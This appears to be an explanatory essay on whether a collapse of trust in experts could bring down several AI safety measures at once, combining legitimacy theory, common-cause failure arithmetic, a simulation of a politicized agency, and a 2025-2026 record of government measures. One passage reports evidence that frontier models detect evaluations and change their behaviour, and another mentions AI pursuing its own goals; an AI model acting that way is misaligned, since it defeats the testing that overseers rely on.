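# Could a loss of trust in experts bring down many AI safety measures at once?

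## Which AI safety measures depend on expert authority

AI safety measures are rules, tests and institutions meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most date from 2023 or later. They include government institutes that test new models, safety policies that companies write for themselves, technical standards, and laws that require developers to disclose what they know about risks. They apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The harms they are meant to prevent range from help with cyberattacks to systems that escape their developers' control.

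Few people can judge for themselves whether an AI safety measure works, so voters and most legislators have to rely on specialists. If politicians and the public stopped trusting those specialists, several measures might lose support together, including some that nobody had criticised. How likely this is depends on why people accept each measure.

### Legitimacy, and how it differs from trust, popularity and law

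Legitimacy, in the descriptive sense that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, is people's acceptance that a body or rule has a right to their obedience, whether or not they like a given decision. A loss of trust in experts threatens this kind of legitimacy. Philosophers also use a normative sense, in which an authority is legitimate only if its power is justified. A testing institute could have either kind of legitimacy without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) covers both senses.

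The test of an authority's legitimacy is whether losers accept its decisions. In *Why Do We Comply With the Judicial Branch?*, the political scientist James Gibson writes that "legitimacy is for losers", since winners rarely ask why they won. His standard example is *Bush v. Gore*, the five-to-four ruling in which the US Supreme Court settled the 2000 presidential election. More than 500 law professors challenged the ruling, yet opposition ended almost at once. Gibson grants that fatigue and resignation may have helped. In AI, the loser might be a company whose model fails a safety test, or a voter who thinks the danger is invented and the rules are a waste of money.

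Gibson warns in *Performance Evaluations Are Not Legitimacy Judgments* against treating approval of a court's performance as a measure of its legitimacy. The same caution applies to polls in which people say they want AI regulated, because they may want rules and still reject the people who write them. On the University of Virginia School of Law's podcast *Common Law Co-Counsel*, Gibson described legitimacy as a "reservoir of goodwill" that changes very slowly and lets an institution get away with unpopular decisions. AI testing institutes have existed for about three years, so they have presumably built up little goodwill.

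Writing about the police in *Legitimacy, trust and legal cynicism*, Jackson and Oliveira (2021) define legitimacy as the belief that an authority has the right to rule, and treat trustworthiness as one of the criteria people use to decide whether it does. A fall in trust therefore need not destroy a body's legitimacy if people have other reasons to accept it, just as many people distrust the tax office but accept its right to collect taxes.

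Institutions can also have legal authority without legitimacy, or the reverse. The South African constitutional court has legal authority, but according to Gibson many of its decisions are largely ignored. The British AI testing institute has no power to compel anyone, yet some companies have given it models to test before release.

### Input, output and process

Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, used Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to distinguish two grounds of democratic legitimacy. With input legitimacy ("by the people"), people comply because the rules express their own preferences, while with output legitimacy ("for the people"), they comply because the rules solve problems that they could not solve alone, through markets, or by voluntary cooperation.

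The EU AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI across all sectors, is the best example of input legitimacy in this field. The European Parliament passed it after extensive public consultation. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a comparison of six governance arrangements, Tony Rost (2026) judges that no other AI regulation has stronger democratic authorisation. The UK AI Security Institute was not created by legislation, so it has to rely on output legitimacy, which depends on its tests producing useful findings. For example, it found that frontier models can complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience.

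Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third ground, which she called throughput. It concerns the quality of the process that turns public demands into policy, including whether decision-makers are accountable, their work is transparent, and outside groups can get a hearing. Critics of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models raised this kind of objection when they said its drafting gave industry better access than civil society. Their complaint would stand even if the code worked well and an elected parliament had authorised it.

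Scholars often assume that good results can make up for a lack of public participation, and the reverse. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, explain that good process cannot make up for bad results or a lack of participation, but bad process can discredit both good results and participation. They also think process matters most where voters are far from the decision and results are unclear in the short term. AI safety fits that description well. When a measure succeeds, nobody can point to the catastrophe it prevented. The public can still see whether the people in charge seem competent, honest and independent, and a hostile campaign would attack those qualities.

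### The measures and their supports

A measure is expert-legitimated when the main reason given for obeying it is the technical competence and independence of the people behind it. The measures below fit this definition to very different degrees.

Government testing institutes examine frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Third-party evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, do similar work outside both government and the developer. Thresholds set the point at which extra precautions begin. A computing threshold is based on the number of operations used to train a model, while a capability threshold is based on what the model can do,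 such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. Company safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tie precautions to capability thresholds.

Technical standards turn broad legal duties into specifications engineers can follow. International scientific reports, mainly the International AI Safety Report, summarise the research for governments. Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

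| Measure | What experts decide | What else supports it | Who can withdraw that support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing institutes | What to test, how, and what a result means | An executive decision; developers' cooperation | The government of the day; developers |
| Third-party evaluators | Nearly everything in the assessment | Agreements with developers; funding | Developers; funders |
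| Computing thresholds | Which number stands for danger | Statute, where a legislature has adopted one | The legislature, or an agency with power to amend |
| Company frameworks and capability thresholds | Where the line lies and whether a model has crossed it | The company's promise; in California, a duty to publish and comply | The company, within the law |
| Technical standards | Most of the content | Legal advantages for firms that follow them | Lawmakers |
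| International scientific reports | The content and its wording | Sponsorship by governments | Sponsoring governments |
| Disclosure laws | Mainly how to read what developers disclose | Statute | Legislatures and courts |

Voters directly authorise very few of these measures. They have influence through statutes, but even statutes leave hard questions to specialists. The European Parliament voted for fairness, transparency and human oversight, but CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, must work out what those words require of a product, and no electorate authorised their committees. Partly for that reason, Rost rates the AI Act's legitimacy as "strained". He gives the UK institute the same rating and rates company commitments as "failing". He rates the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices as "adequate", partly because of its decades of legislative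 mandate and demonstrated competence. These are one analyst's ratings from early 2026, based on the normative standard of whether an arrangement offers reasons that the people under it could reasonably accept. They don't measure how many people actually accept it.

Computing thresholds depend heavily on experts when legislators choose the figure, but much less when officials apply it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and an auditor can check that number without a theory of AI danger. A capability threshold needs expert judgment every time it is applied, because someone has to decide from test results whether the model has crossed it.

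### Why AI leans so heavily on experts

The public depends on experts both to identify the dangers of frontier AI and to explain them, because many of the gravest harms lie in the future and the evidence for them consists of test scores. After a plane crash, by contrast, people may need investigators to explain the cause, but they can tell from the wreckage and the deaths that something went wrong.

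Laypeople can check some AI systems. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was only marginally better at this than untrained volunteers. Trade secrecy hid how it worked, but Rost argues that forced disclosure would mostly solve this, since anyone with statistical training could assess the program. Frontier models are harder to check. Rost doubts that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and training logs would be enough to establish what the model can do. He cites evidence that frontier models detect when they are being evaluated, with up to 80% accuracy, and adjust their behaviour.

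AI evaluations are less conclusive than nuclear inspections, which are a popular model for AI governance. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material. AI evaluators can show that a model has an ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one. The public therefore has to trust experts who, if honest, will admit they are unsure, and opponents can always present that admission as proof that the experts know nothing.

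The speed of AI development makes safety measures more dependent on experts. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) sets out the case for expert leadership: AI moves faster than democratic deliberation, voting does not produce sound science, and public debate swings between exaggerated fear and exaggerated hope. She also gives the counterargument that many decisions about AI depend on effects on privacy or work, which ordinary people can weigh well. This seems right, but ordinary people are less able to judge whether a particular model could help build a weapon.

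Some of this reliance on experts may also be habit. In *Technocracy vs populism*, freedomandutility (2021), a pseudonymous member of the effective altruism movement, writes that the movement, which supplied much of the early interest in AI risk, tends to favour expert decision-making without having thought the matter through. The post offers impressions and no data, but a commenter who disagreed with much of it admitted becoming a technocrat mostly because like-minded people around them were.

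### Backlash, populism and politicization

Backlash is organised political opposition that attacks a measure's makers and their motives as well as its content. Arguing that a safety rule costs too much is ordinary politics. In *Backlash Against International Courts*, Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch reserve the word for criticism that triggers major reform of an institution or its dismantling, and call milder resistance pushback. Using their definition here would assume an answer to the question of whether attacks on experts bring measures down. Their evidence is still a reason for caution, because in *Special Issue* (2018), which draws on five case studies, they found that pushback was widespread but attempts to diminish or destroy a court's authority were very rare.

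Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. Experts often count as part of that elite. Mede and Schäfer (2020), in *Science-related populism*, describe a variant in which academics are the elite and the dispute is over who may make decisions about science and who may say what is true. They add that much criticism of science is not populist, such as the ethical worries people have about biotechnology, or the research corporations commission to cast doubt on inconvenient findings. By the same reasoning, a chip company that lobbies against a testing rule is not being populist, even if it uses populist language.

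A technical body or question is politicized when it becomes a matter of party conflict or comes under politicians' direct control. Gibson's research on courts suggests why this is dangerous. He finds that Americans tolerate judges with ideologies, but that seeing judges as "politicians in robes" damages legitimacy. But politicians can take direct control without any public quarrel. British ministers changed the scope of their institute twice in 15 months, and Rost describes the changes as political, not technical.

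Public anger about AI is different from anger at AI safety experts. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), an advocacy piece on business and human rights, describes communities fighting data centres and unease at how few companies control the most powerful systems. Its remedies include independent auditing and shared safety standards. This anger could well strengthen measures that depend on expert authority, unless people come to see the auditors as part of the industry.

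### What would count as collapse

The simplest way to end a safety measure is to abolish it, as when a legislature repeals a law or a government closes an office. In January 2025, a US executive order revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements.

Hollowing out is harder to spot because the body keeps its name and legal existence but loses its staff, its independence or its published output. Gibson mentions a Bulgarian government that, during a long feud with the constitutional court, shut off the electricity to the court's building, which stopped the elevators. A body that gets a new name or a narrower remit does not count as hollowed out if it can still do its main work and publish what it finds.

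In the remaining form, a body keeps testing or reporting, but those who should act on its findings start to ignore them. Institutes without legal powers are the most exposed to this, because a developer can disregard them without breaking any law.

A loss of trust in experts could push several measures into either of these states at about the same time only if the distrust spread from the body under attack to others and led to lost funding, lost cooperation or repeal.

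On a rival view, AI safety measures fall for reasons that have little to do with trust. Governments compete for mobile firms and capital, and Scharpf showed how this limits the rules they can keep. Companies also compete, so when one relaxes its safety policy, the others have a commercial reason to follow. A new president can revoke a predecessor's orders whatever the public thinks of scientists. Some measures never get started. By early 2025, for example, only three of the EU's 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities that the AI Act requires. On this view, several measures could still fail together, because the same officeholder or market pressure affects them all, but attacks on experts would accompany the failures or excuse them rather than cause them.

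If the rival view is right, disclosure laws that need few experts should be as vulnerable to a change of government as testing institutes with the same legal protection, and public confidence in the testers should make little difference. If trust matters, the damage should follow attacks on the experts' credibility and reach even bodies the attackers have no legal power over.

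## How several safeguards can fail from one cause

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause brings down several safeguards at about the same time. Suppose a nuclear reactor has three computers, any of which can shut it down in an emergency. If all three run the same program, a single bug can disable them all. Wyman and Johnson raised this problem in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* as reactors moved to digital controls. In older hardware, failures from a shared cause often came at different times, which gave operators a chance to catch the first before the others followed.

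Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how far techniques for making AI systems behave safely would fail for the same reasons. Suppose there are ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and any one of them is enough to prevent a disaster. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is one in ten. Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many weaknesses. They left governance aside, but one weakness on their list is partly political: people may be unwilling to accept the "safety tax", the extra money or lost performance needed to make a system safe. If the public no longer believed the experts, it might refuse to accept that tax for any safety measure.

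### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have long estimated these risks with the beta-factor model, which goes back to Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). It splits each component's probability of failure, Q, into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that the component shares with the others in its group, and whenever a shared cause strikes, the whole group fails. The rest comes from causes that affect the component alone. A standard reference, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), gives the formulas:

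- probability that a given component fails from its own causes: (1 − β) × Q
- probability that the whole group fails from a shared cause: β × Q

If three pumps each fail to start once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, all three will fail together about once in a thousand attempts, and adding a fourth pump hardly helps.

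The model is crude because, in reactor records, a shared cause often damages only some of the components. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission found it reasonably accurate for groups of up to three or four components but too pessimistic for larger ones. It is still in use, and *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the common models. But the Commission's own plant models now use the alpha-factor model, which estimates separately how often two, three or more components fail together.

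### A worked example

Suppose a government testing institute, a third-party evaluator, a company safety framework, a technical standard and a disclosure law each have a 20% chance of failing over the next few years. The 20% figure is illustrative, and nobody has measured the actual figure for AI safety measures.

1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.2^5 = 0.00032, or 0.032%. That is about one in 3,000.
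2. Now suppose that a shared shock, such as a successful campaign against AI experts, has a 6% chance of happening and fells all five measures if it does. The shock then accounts for 6 of each measure's 20 percentage points of risk, so β is 30%.
3. To keep each measure's total risk at 20%, its risk when there is no shock, p, must satisfy 0.06 + 0.94p = 0.20. This gives p = 0.14 / 0.94, or 14.9%.
4. All five fail if the shock happens, or if it doesn't and each fails for its own reasons. The probability is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.149^5, or about 6.0%.

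Total failure is now about 190 times more likely, although no single measure is more likely to fail and the expected number of failures is still one (5 × 0.2). An analyst who assessed the measures one at a time would therefore miss the change.

Some diversity among the measures greatly reduces the chance that all five fail. If two are immune to the shock, each still has a 20% chance of failing for other reasons. The three exposed measures all fail with probability 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.149^3, or 6.3%. Multiplying by 0.2^2 for the immune pair gives about 0.25%. That is eight times the figure for independent failures, but a twenty-fourth of the figure when the shock reaches all five.

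The shared shock makes it less likely that any measure fails. With independent failures, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With the shock, it is 1 − 0.94 × 0.851^5, or 58%, because the average number of failures is unchanged but they are more likely to happen together. A few years without a failure are therefore poor evidence that the measures are safe from a shared cause. This result depends on holding each measure's total risk at 20%. If the shock came on top of the existing 20%, the chance of at least one failure would rise slightly, to 69%.

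The example also counts one surviving measure as a success, which is optimistic, since a disclosure law is less useful if nobody competent is left to read what companies disclose. If losing any three of the five measures counts as collapse, the shared shock raises the probability only from 5.8% to 8.5%. The shock therefore matters far more if any one measure is enough on its own than if most of them have to work together.

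### The trust, control and resource channels

A single shock can hit several safety measures only if something connects them. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), a guide from the UN's nuclear agency, uses the term "coupling factor" for a feature that exposes a group of components to the same cause of failure, such as a shared design, location or maintenance routine. It also separates the event that makes a component vulnerable from the event that sets off the failure. If workers forget to seal a pump's control cabinet, the pump keeps working until a steam leak makes the room humid. Distrust of experts could similarly build up for years without visible effect until a scandal causes the safety measures to collapse.

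Ma and colleagues prefer a version of the alpha-factor model that counts failures separately for each coupling factor, so an analyst can see which components a given cause could affect. AI safety measures have at least three coupling factors worth separating: public trust, political control and shared resources.

In the trust channel, the public stops believing experts and withdraws its support or compliance. For this to bring a measure down, people must hear an attack on some experts and believe it, extend their distrust to experts whom nobody accused, and care enough that legislators or companies change course. If measures fail this way, surveys should show confidence falling before the measures fail. The damage should also spread to other countries, for example to a testing institute abroad. Capability thresholds should weaken more than computing thresholds, because they take more expert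 judgment to apply.

Through the control channel, one officeholder or court ruling can undo many measures without any change in public opinion, because the measures all depend on the same legal authority, such as a president's power to dismiss agency heads. The damage should follow legal boundaries, with bodies created by executive decision falling while statutes and foreign institutes survive. It should also come soon after an election or a ruling. A later government could formally restore the measures just as quickly, though it might struggle to get the staff back.

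Safeguards can also fail together through the resource channel, when bodies that look independent share funders, staff, data or access to AI models. If several evaluators rely on the same few donors, or on one developer's permission to test its models, they will all weaken when that support ends, even if the public trusts them and no official has interfered with them. They would probably decline gradually, running fewer tests and publishing reports later, while organisations with their own income carried on.

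A single attack can use more than one channel. A president can more easily close an institute that voters already distrust, and firing its scientists may lower trust further. The order of events therefore won't always show which channel did the damage. Measures that only one channel could have affected are the most informative. For example, if American politicians attacked AI testers and the British institute then lost support at home, American political control could not explain the loss, although a decision by American developers to withhold their models might.

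The risk depends heavily on how many measures each channel can reach. If the single shock in the worked example is replaced with two unrelated ones, each with a 6% probability, the chance of losing all five measures falls from 6.0% to about 0.5%. In this version, a control shock brings down three of the measures and a resource shock brings down the other two. Control usually ends at a border, and a funding cut affects only those who relied on the money. Distrust could in principle spread across countries and types of institution, so it would be the most dangerous channel if it proved strong.

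### A simulation of a politicized agency

An institution can lose its legitimacy and keep working, or stop working while people still accept its authority. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding* (Ray, 2026) explores this by simulating an agency that funds research. Such agencies rely on peer review, in which scientists judge one another's proposals. When the simulated scientists think politics is driving the decisions, they can refuse to review, flood the agency with extra proposals, or both. The agency responds by replacing missing reviewers with AI and raising reviewers' pay. Members of the public accept the AI reviews, reject them, or go to court. Scientists and members of the public tend to copy others who are doing better.

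In the baseline run, every scientist eventually flooded the agency with proposals. The load rose to 2.5 times its normal level, but reviewing capacity rose to only about 1.6 times normal, even with AI at the maximum the model allowed. Legitimacy fell to zero. Ray then made public acceptance rebuild confidence in the AI reviews about twice as fast, as it might if the agency consulted people and explained its decisions. Legitimacy recovered completely, but the backlog was just as bad. In a third run, with more politicization and a smaller career penalty for refusing to review, every scientist stopped reviewing, and proposals exceeded capacity by about 24 to 1.

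Under some assumptions, the agency kept processing proposals after the public had lost all faith in it. Ray calls this a "zombie" institution. An AI testing institute would be one if it kept publishing results that nobody acted on. The reverse outcome, in which people trust an agency that can't do its work, resembles a testing institute that has lost its staff but is still trusted. Anyone looking for joint failure has to check both whether people trust an institute and whether it can do its work, because a survey of public trust would miss the loss of staff, and a count of reports would miss that everyone ignored them.

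Ray also found a threshold in a set of runs with little resistance from scientists. Legitimacy always recovered when politicization was below about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and always collapsed above it. How quickly the agency could repair its reputation made no difference to the final result. The outcome also depended on how many scientists refused to review at the start. With the other settings at their baseline values, legitimacy recovered if 7% refused and collapsed if 20% did.

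All this is weak evidence about AI safety measures. Ray did not fit the model to data, so the threshold of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any known level of political conflict. The model contains a single agency, so it can't show distrust spreading from one agency to another. It also holds politicization fixed during each run and leaves out the politics of budgets, although a hostile legislature could cut off the agency's funding.

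The frequency of each outcome depends heavily on how the model adds randomness. When each simulated person decided separately, 62 of 100 runs ended with both legitimacy and capacity lost, and 38 with legitimacy restored but the backlog still in place. With a cruder method, about half the runs ended in full recovery and about one in six in a zombie agency. The finding that legitimacy and capacity can diverge is more robust. Ray partly built it in, since the basic equations for capacity don't include legitimacy, but it also held in four alternative versions that linked the two directly.

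### How far to trust the shock model

The biggest weakness of the five-measure example is that nobody knows how likely the shock is. The answer is almost entirely determined by that guess, as other values show:

| Probability of the shock | All five fail, all exposed | All five fail, two immune |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | 0.032% | 0.032% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.036% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 0.10% |
| 6% | 6.0% | 0.25% |
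| 12% | 12.0% | 0.48% |

Even a one-in-a-thousand shock quadruples the chance of total failure. The 2% row corresponds to a β of 10%, which the IAEA suggests as a first guess for machinery, presumably a cautious one. No one knows whether political institutions are more likely than machinery to fail together.

Nuclear engineers also lack data, because multiple failures are so rare that one plant seldom has enough of them to count. The IAEA's guide recommends pooling events from many plants and asking whether each one could have happened at the plant under study. There are only about three years of experience in AI, so the nearest substitute is the record of other expert bodies, such as central banks and vaccine advisers. A case from another field is useful only if the same coupling factors are present. We can learn little about a grant-funded evaluator from an attack on a central bank, unless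 the damage came through a loss of public trust.

The severity of the shock is just as uncertain as its probability. The example uses what engineers call a lethal shock, which causes every measure it reaches to fail. Suppose the 6% shock instead left each measure with a 50% chance of survival, while each measure's total risk of failure stayed at 20%. The probability that all five fail would drop from 6.0% to about 0.2%. Most political attacks are probably closer to this milder case, since a statute or a loyal constituency may protect even a very unpopular body.

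Immunity to common-cause failure is harder to judge than the table suggests. The IAEA's guide normally treats fully different components as immune, but warns that different machines can contain identical parts. A disclosure law and a third-party evaluator look very different, but if officials need the evaluator to make sense of what companies disclose, the law is more exposed to an attack on evaluators than its text suggests.

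The beta-factor model does not cover this dependence of one measure on another. When one component's failure causes the next, engineers call it a cascade and analyse it separately. Distrust may well spread from one expert body to another in this way, with each failure making the next more likely. Measures can also support each other. California's disclosure law, for example, gives a company's safety framework some protection if the company loses interest in it.

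A failure might also lead people to defend the remaining measures. Donors could replace lost funding, or a legislature could write a threatened measure into law. Suppose the five measures come under attack one after another, and the first has a 20% chance of failing. If its failure raises the risk to each of the others to 30%, the chance of losing all five is 0.2 × 0.3^4, or 0.16%. If people instead defend the others and cut each risk to 10%, the chance is 0.002%, far below the figure for independent failures. The arithmetic doesn't show which reaction is more likely.

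Resistance by experts can also backfire. In Ray's simulation, scientists who refused to cooperate with a politicized agency reduced its capacity and damaged confidence in its reviews. When the agency raised reviewers' pay to win them back, the simulated public could see the money as a bribe. AI testers who resigned in protest could likewise leave an institute less capable and less trusted, although their resignations might also alert people who had not been paying attention.

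Adding more safeguards has risks of its own. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards for nuclear sites could make them less secure. Each guard may make less effort because others are on duty, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. In AI governance, a legislature might put off a testing law because company frameworks already exist, and companies might do less testing because a government institute does some. Each new expert body is also another place where a scandal could begin, and if people don't distinguish between AI experts, that scandal could damage trust in all the other bodies.

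## What happened to government AI safety measures in 2025 and 2026

AI safety measures first came under serious political pressure in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the US presidency. This section covers what has happened since then to ten measures in the United States, Europe and elsewhere. In most cases, officials gave a reason for what they did.

| Measure | Ground given for it | Who can undo it | State by December 2026 | Reason given for any change |
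|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Risks to security, safety and rights | Any president | Repealed January 2025 | It burdened developers |
| US testing centre (now CAISSI) | Expert testing of frontier models | The administration; Congress, through its budget | Open, but without a permanent head and publishing much less | Innovation in 2025; security and coordination in 2026 |
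| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | AI-enabled cyberattacks | Any president | Framework complete, terms secret | The order makes the benchmarks classified |
| UK AI Security Institute | Expert testing of frontier models | Ministers | New name and narrower remit; still testing and publishing | A focus on security and crime |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Systemic risk | EU legislators | In force since August 2025 | No change |
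| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Health, safety and fundamental rights | EU legislators | Start moved from August 2026 to December 2027 or later | Standards not ready; cost to firms |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientific consensus | Sponsoring governments | Second edition out, without US backing | The US gave none |
| California's SB 53 | Openness about catastrophic risk | State legislature; courts; Congress | In force since January 2026 | No change |
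| New York's RAISE Act | Openness about catastrophic risk | State legislature; courts; Congress | Takes effect January 2027 | Amended to resemble California's law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Openness, checked by outside auditors | State legislature; courts; Congress | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | No change |

### Repeal, renaming and delay in 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, was the broadest US measure. Among other things, it made developers report any training run above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results with the government. Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. His order also covered other Biden policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That order therefore ended the reporting duty, the sharing of test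 results and dozens of tasks for federal agencies without anyone having to show that the experts behind them were wrong. The administration later described this kind of repeal as "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on developers in a Federal Register order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. The same week, British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or free speech. The timing suggests that the ministers had American policy in mind, though they didn't say so.

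The British institute, AISI, lost part of its remit but kept working. In July 2026, it published hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, and announced plans to test a third. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart.

The US institute, which the Commerce Department set up under Biden, outlived the repeal of Biden's order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI, and the department told it to look for security holes and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. At this point the centre had new priorities but continued its testing work. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation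 of the Institute's core mission" and attributed it partly to support from both parties.

The European Commission's main argument for delaying parts of the EU AI Act was that the technical standards were late, so companies would have to obey rules before they knew how to comply. The experts' slowness gave politicians a reason to postpone a law that a parliament had passed, but the delay had little to do with Washington or with anyone's opinion of experts. In July 2025, more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. EU legislators accepted new dates of December 2027 for most of these rules and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models, including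 the computing threshold, kept to their schedule.

More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the second edition of the International AI Safety Report in February 2026 with the backing of about 30 countries and international organisations. The United States had supported the first edition but declined to back this one, and gave no public reason. The US government has more influence over leading AI companies than any other government, and it is now less likely to act on the report.

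### State laws and the attempts to override them

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report shaped the new law, but officials need few experts to enforce it. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

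New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost them $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

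National politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws, a step known as pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that autumn. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. In it he also threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would replace much state regulation.

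Congress had not agreed on AI safeguards by the autumn. In mid-September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported no progress, while some House Democrats were demanding that members stay in Washington until they had passed safeguards. The three state laws were still on the books in December.

The supporters of pre-emption mostly argued that a patchwork of 50 state rules would slow American companies down and help China. This argument is about cost and jurisdiction, and someone who fully trusted AI evaluators could accept it. Pre-emption also failed in a Republican Senate, partly because Republican governors and attorneys general wanted to keep their own powers. The state laws thus had other politicians with a stake in defending them, a protection that no federal testing body had.

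### The US testing centre in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company let only about 40 organisations use it. This gave the government good reason to want its own testers. But that same month the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, then removed him after four days.

Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the company had refused to give the military unrestricted use of its technology, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, wrote that many people blamed Burns's removal on hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. The Commerce Department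 instead praised the scientific leadership of his replacement, Chris Fall.

In May the centre expanded its work by signing agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the White House's earlier policy. According to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, developers often supply versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see what a model can do. The agreements also allowed for tests in classified settings. Days later the announcement disappeared from the government's website, and Reuters could not establish why (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*).

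Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. It created a new procedure for testing models' hacking abilities:

1. Several agencies build a classified set of benchmarks to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
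3. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order bars officials from turning any of this into a compulsory licence. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days for the review. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, while NIST has only a consulting role.

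The Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and provides no new funding. It also saw a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models behave according to human values, to AI security, such as stopping cyberattacks. This procedure could miss an AI that pursues its own goals but is not good at hacking.

A week after the order, officials told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it had reviewed, though it was to keep testing models for the government's own use. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, described the halt as a pause while agencies put the order into effect. The Journal's sources linked the halt to worries that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also described a dispute over areas of responsibility.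 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who helped to order the halt, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had both gained from the new procedure, and some officials thought a new group was taking over work the centre already did.

Politicians in both parties criticised the halt. In a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, called the centre's experts "a trusted resource" for American AI companies and asked the White House to let them publish where possible. He argued that open findings helped the United States compete and helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In a letter six weeks later, Khanna made a similar complaint about the missing research on China.

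On July 20 Fall resigned after three months. Quartz (2026) found no public explanation, though Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for three weeks, became the centre's acting head. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the centre was still working out standards for AI when Fall left.

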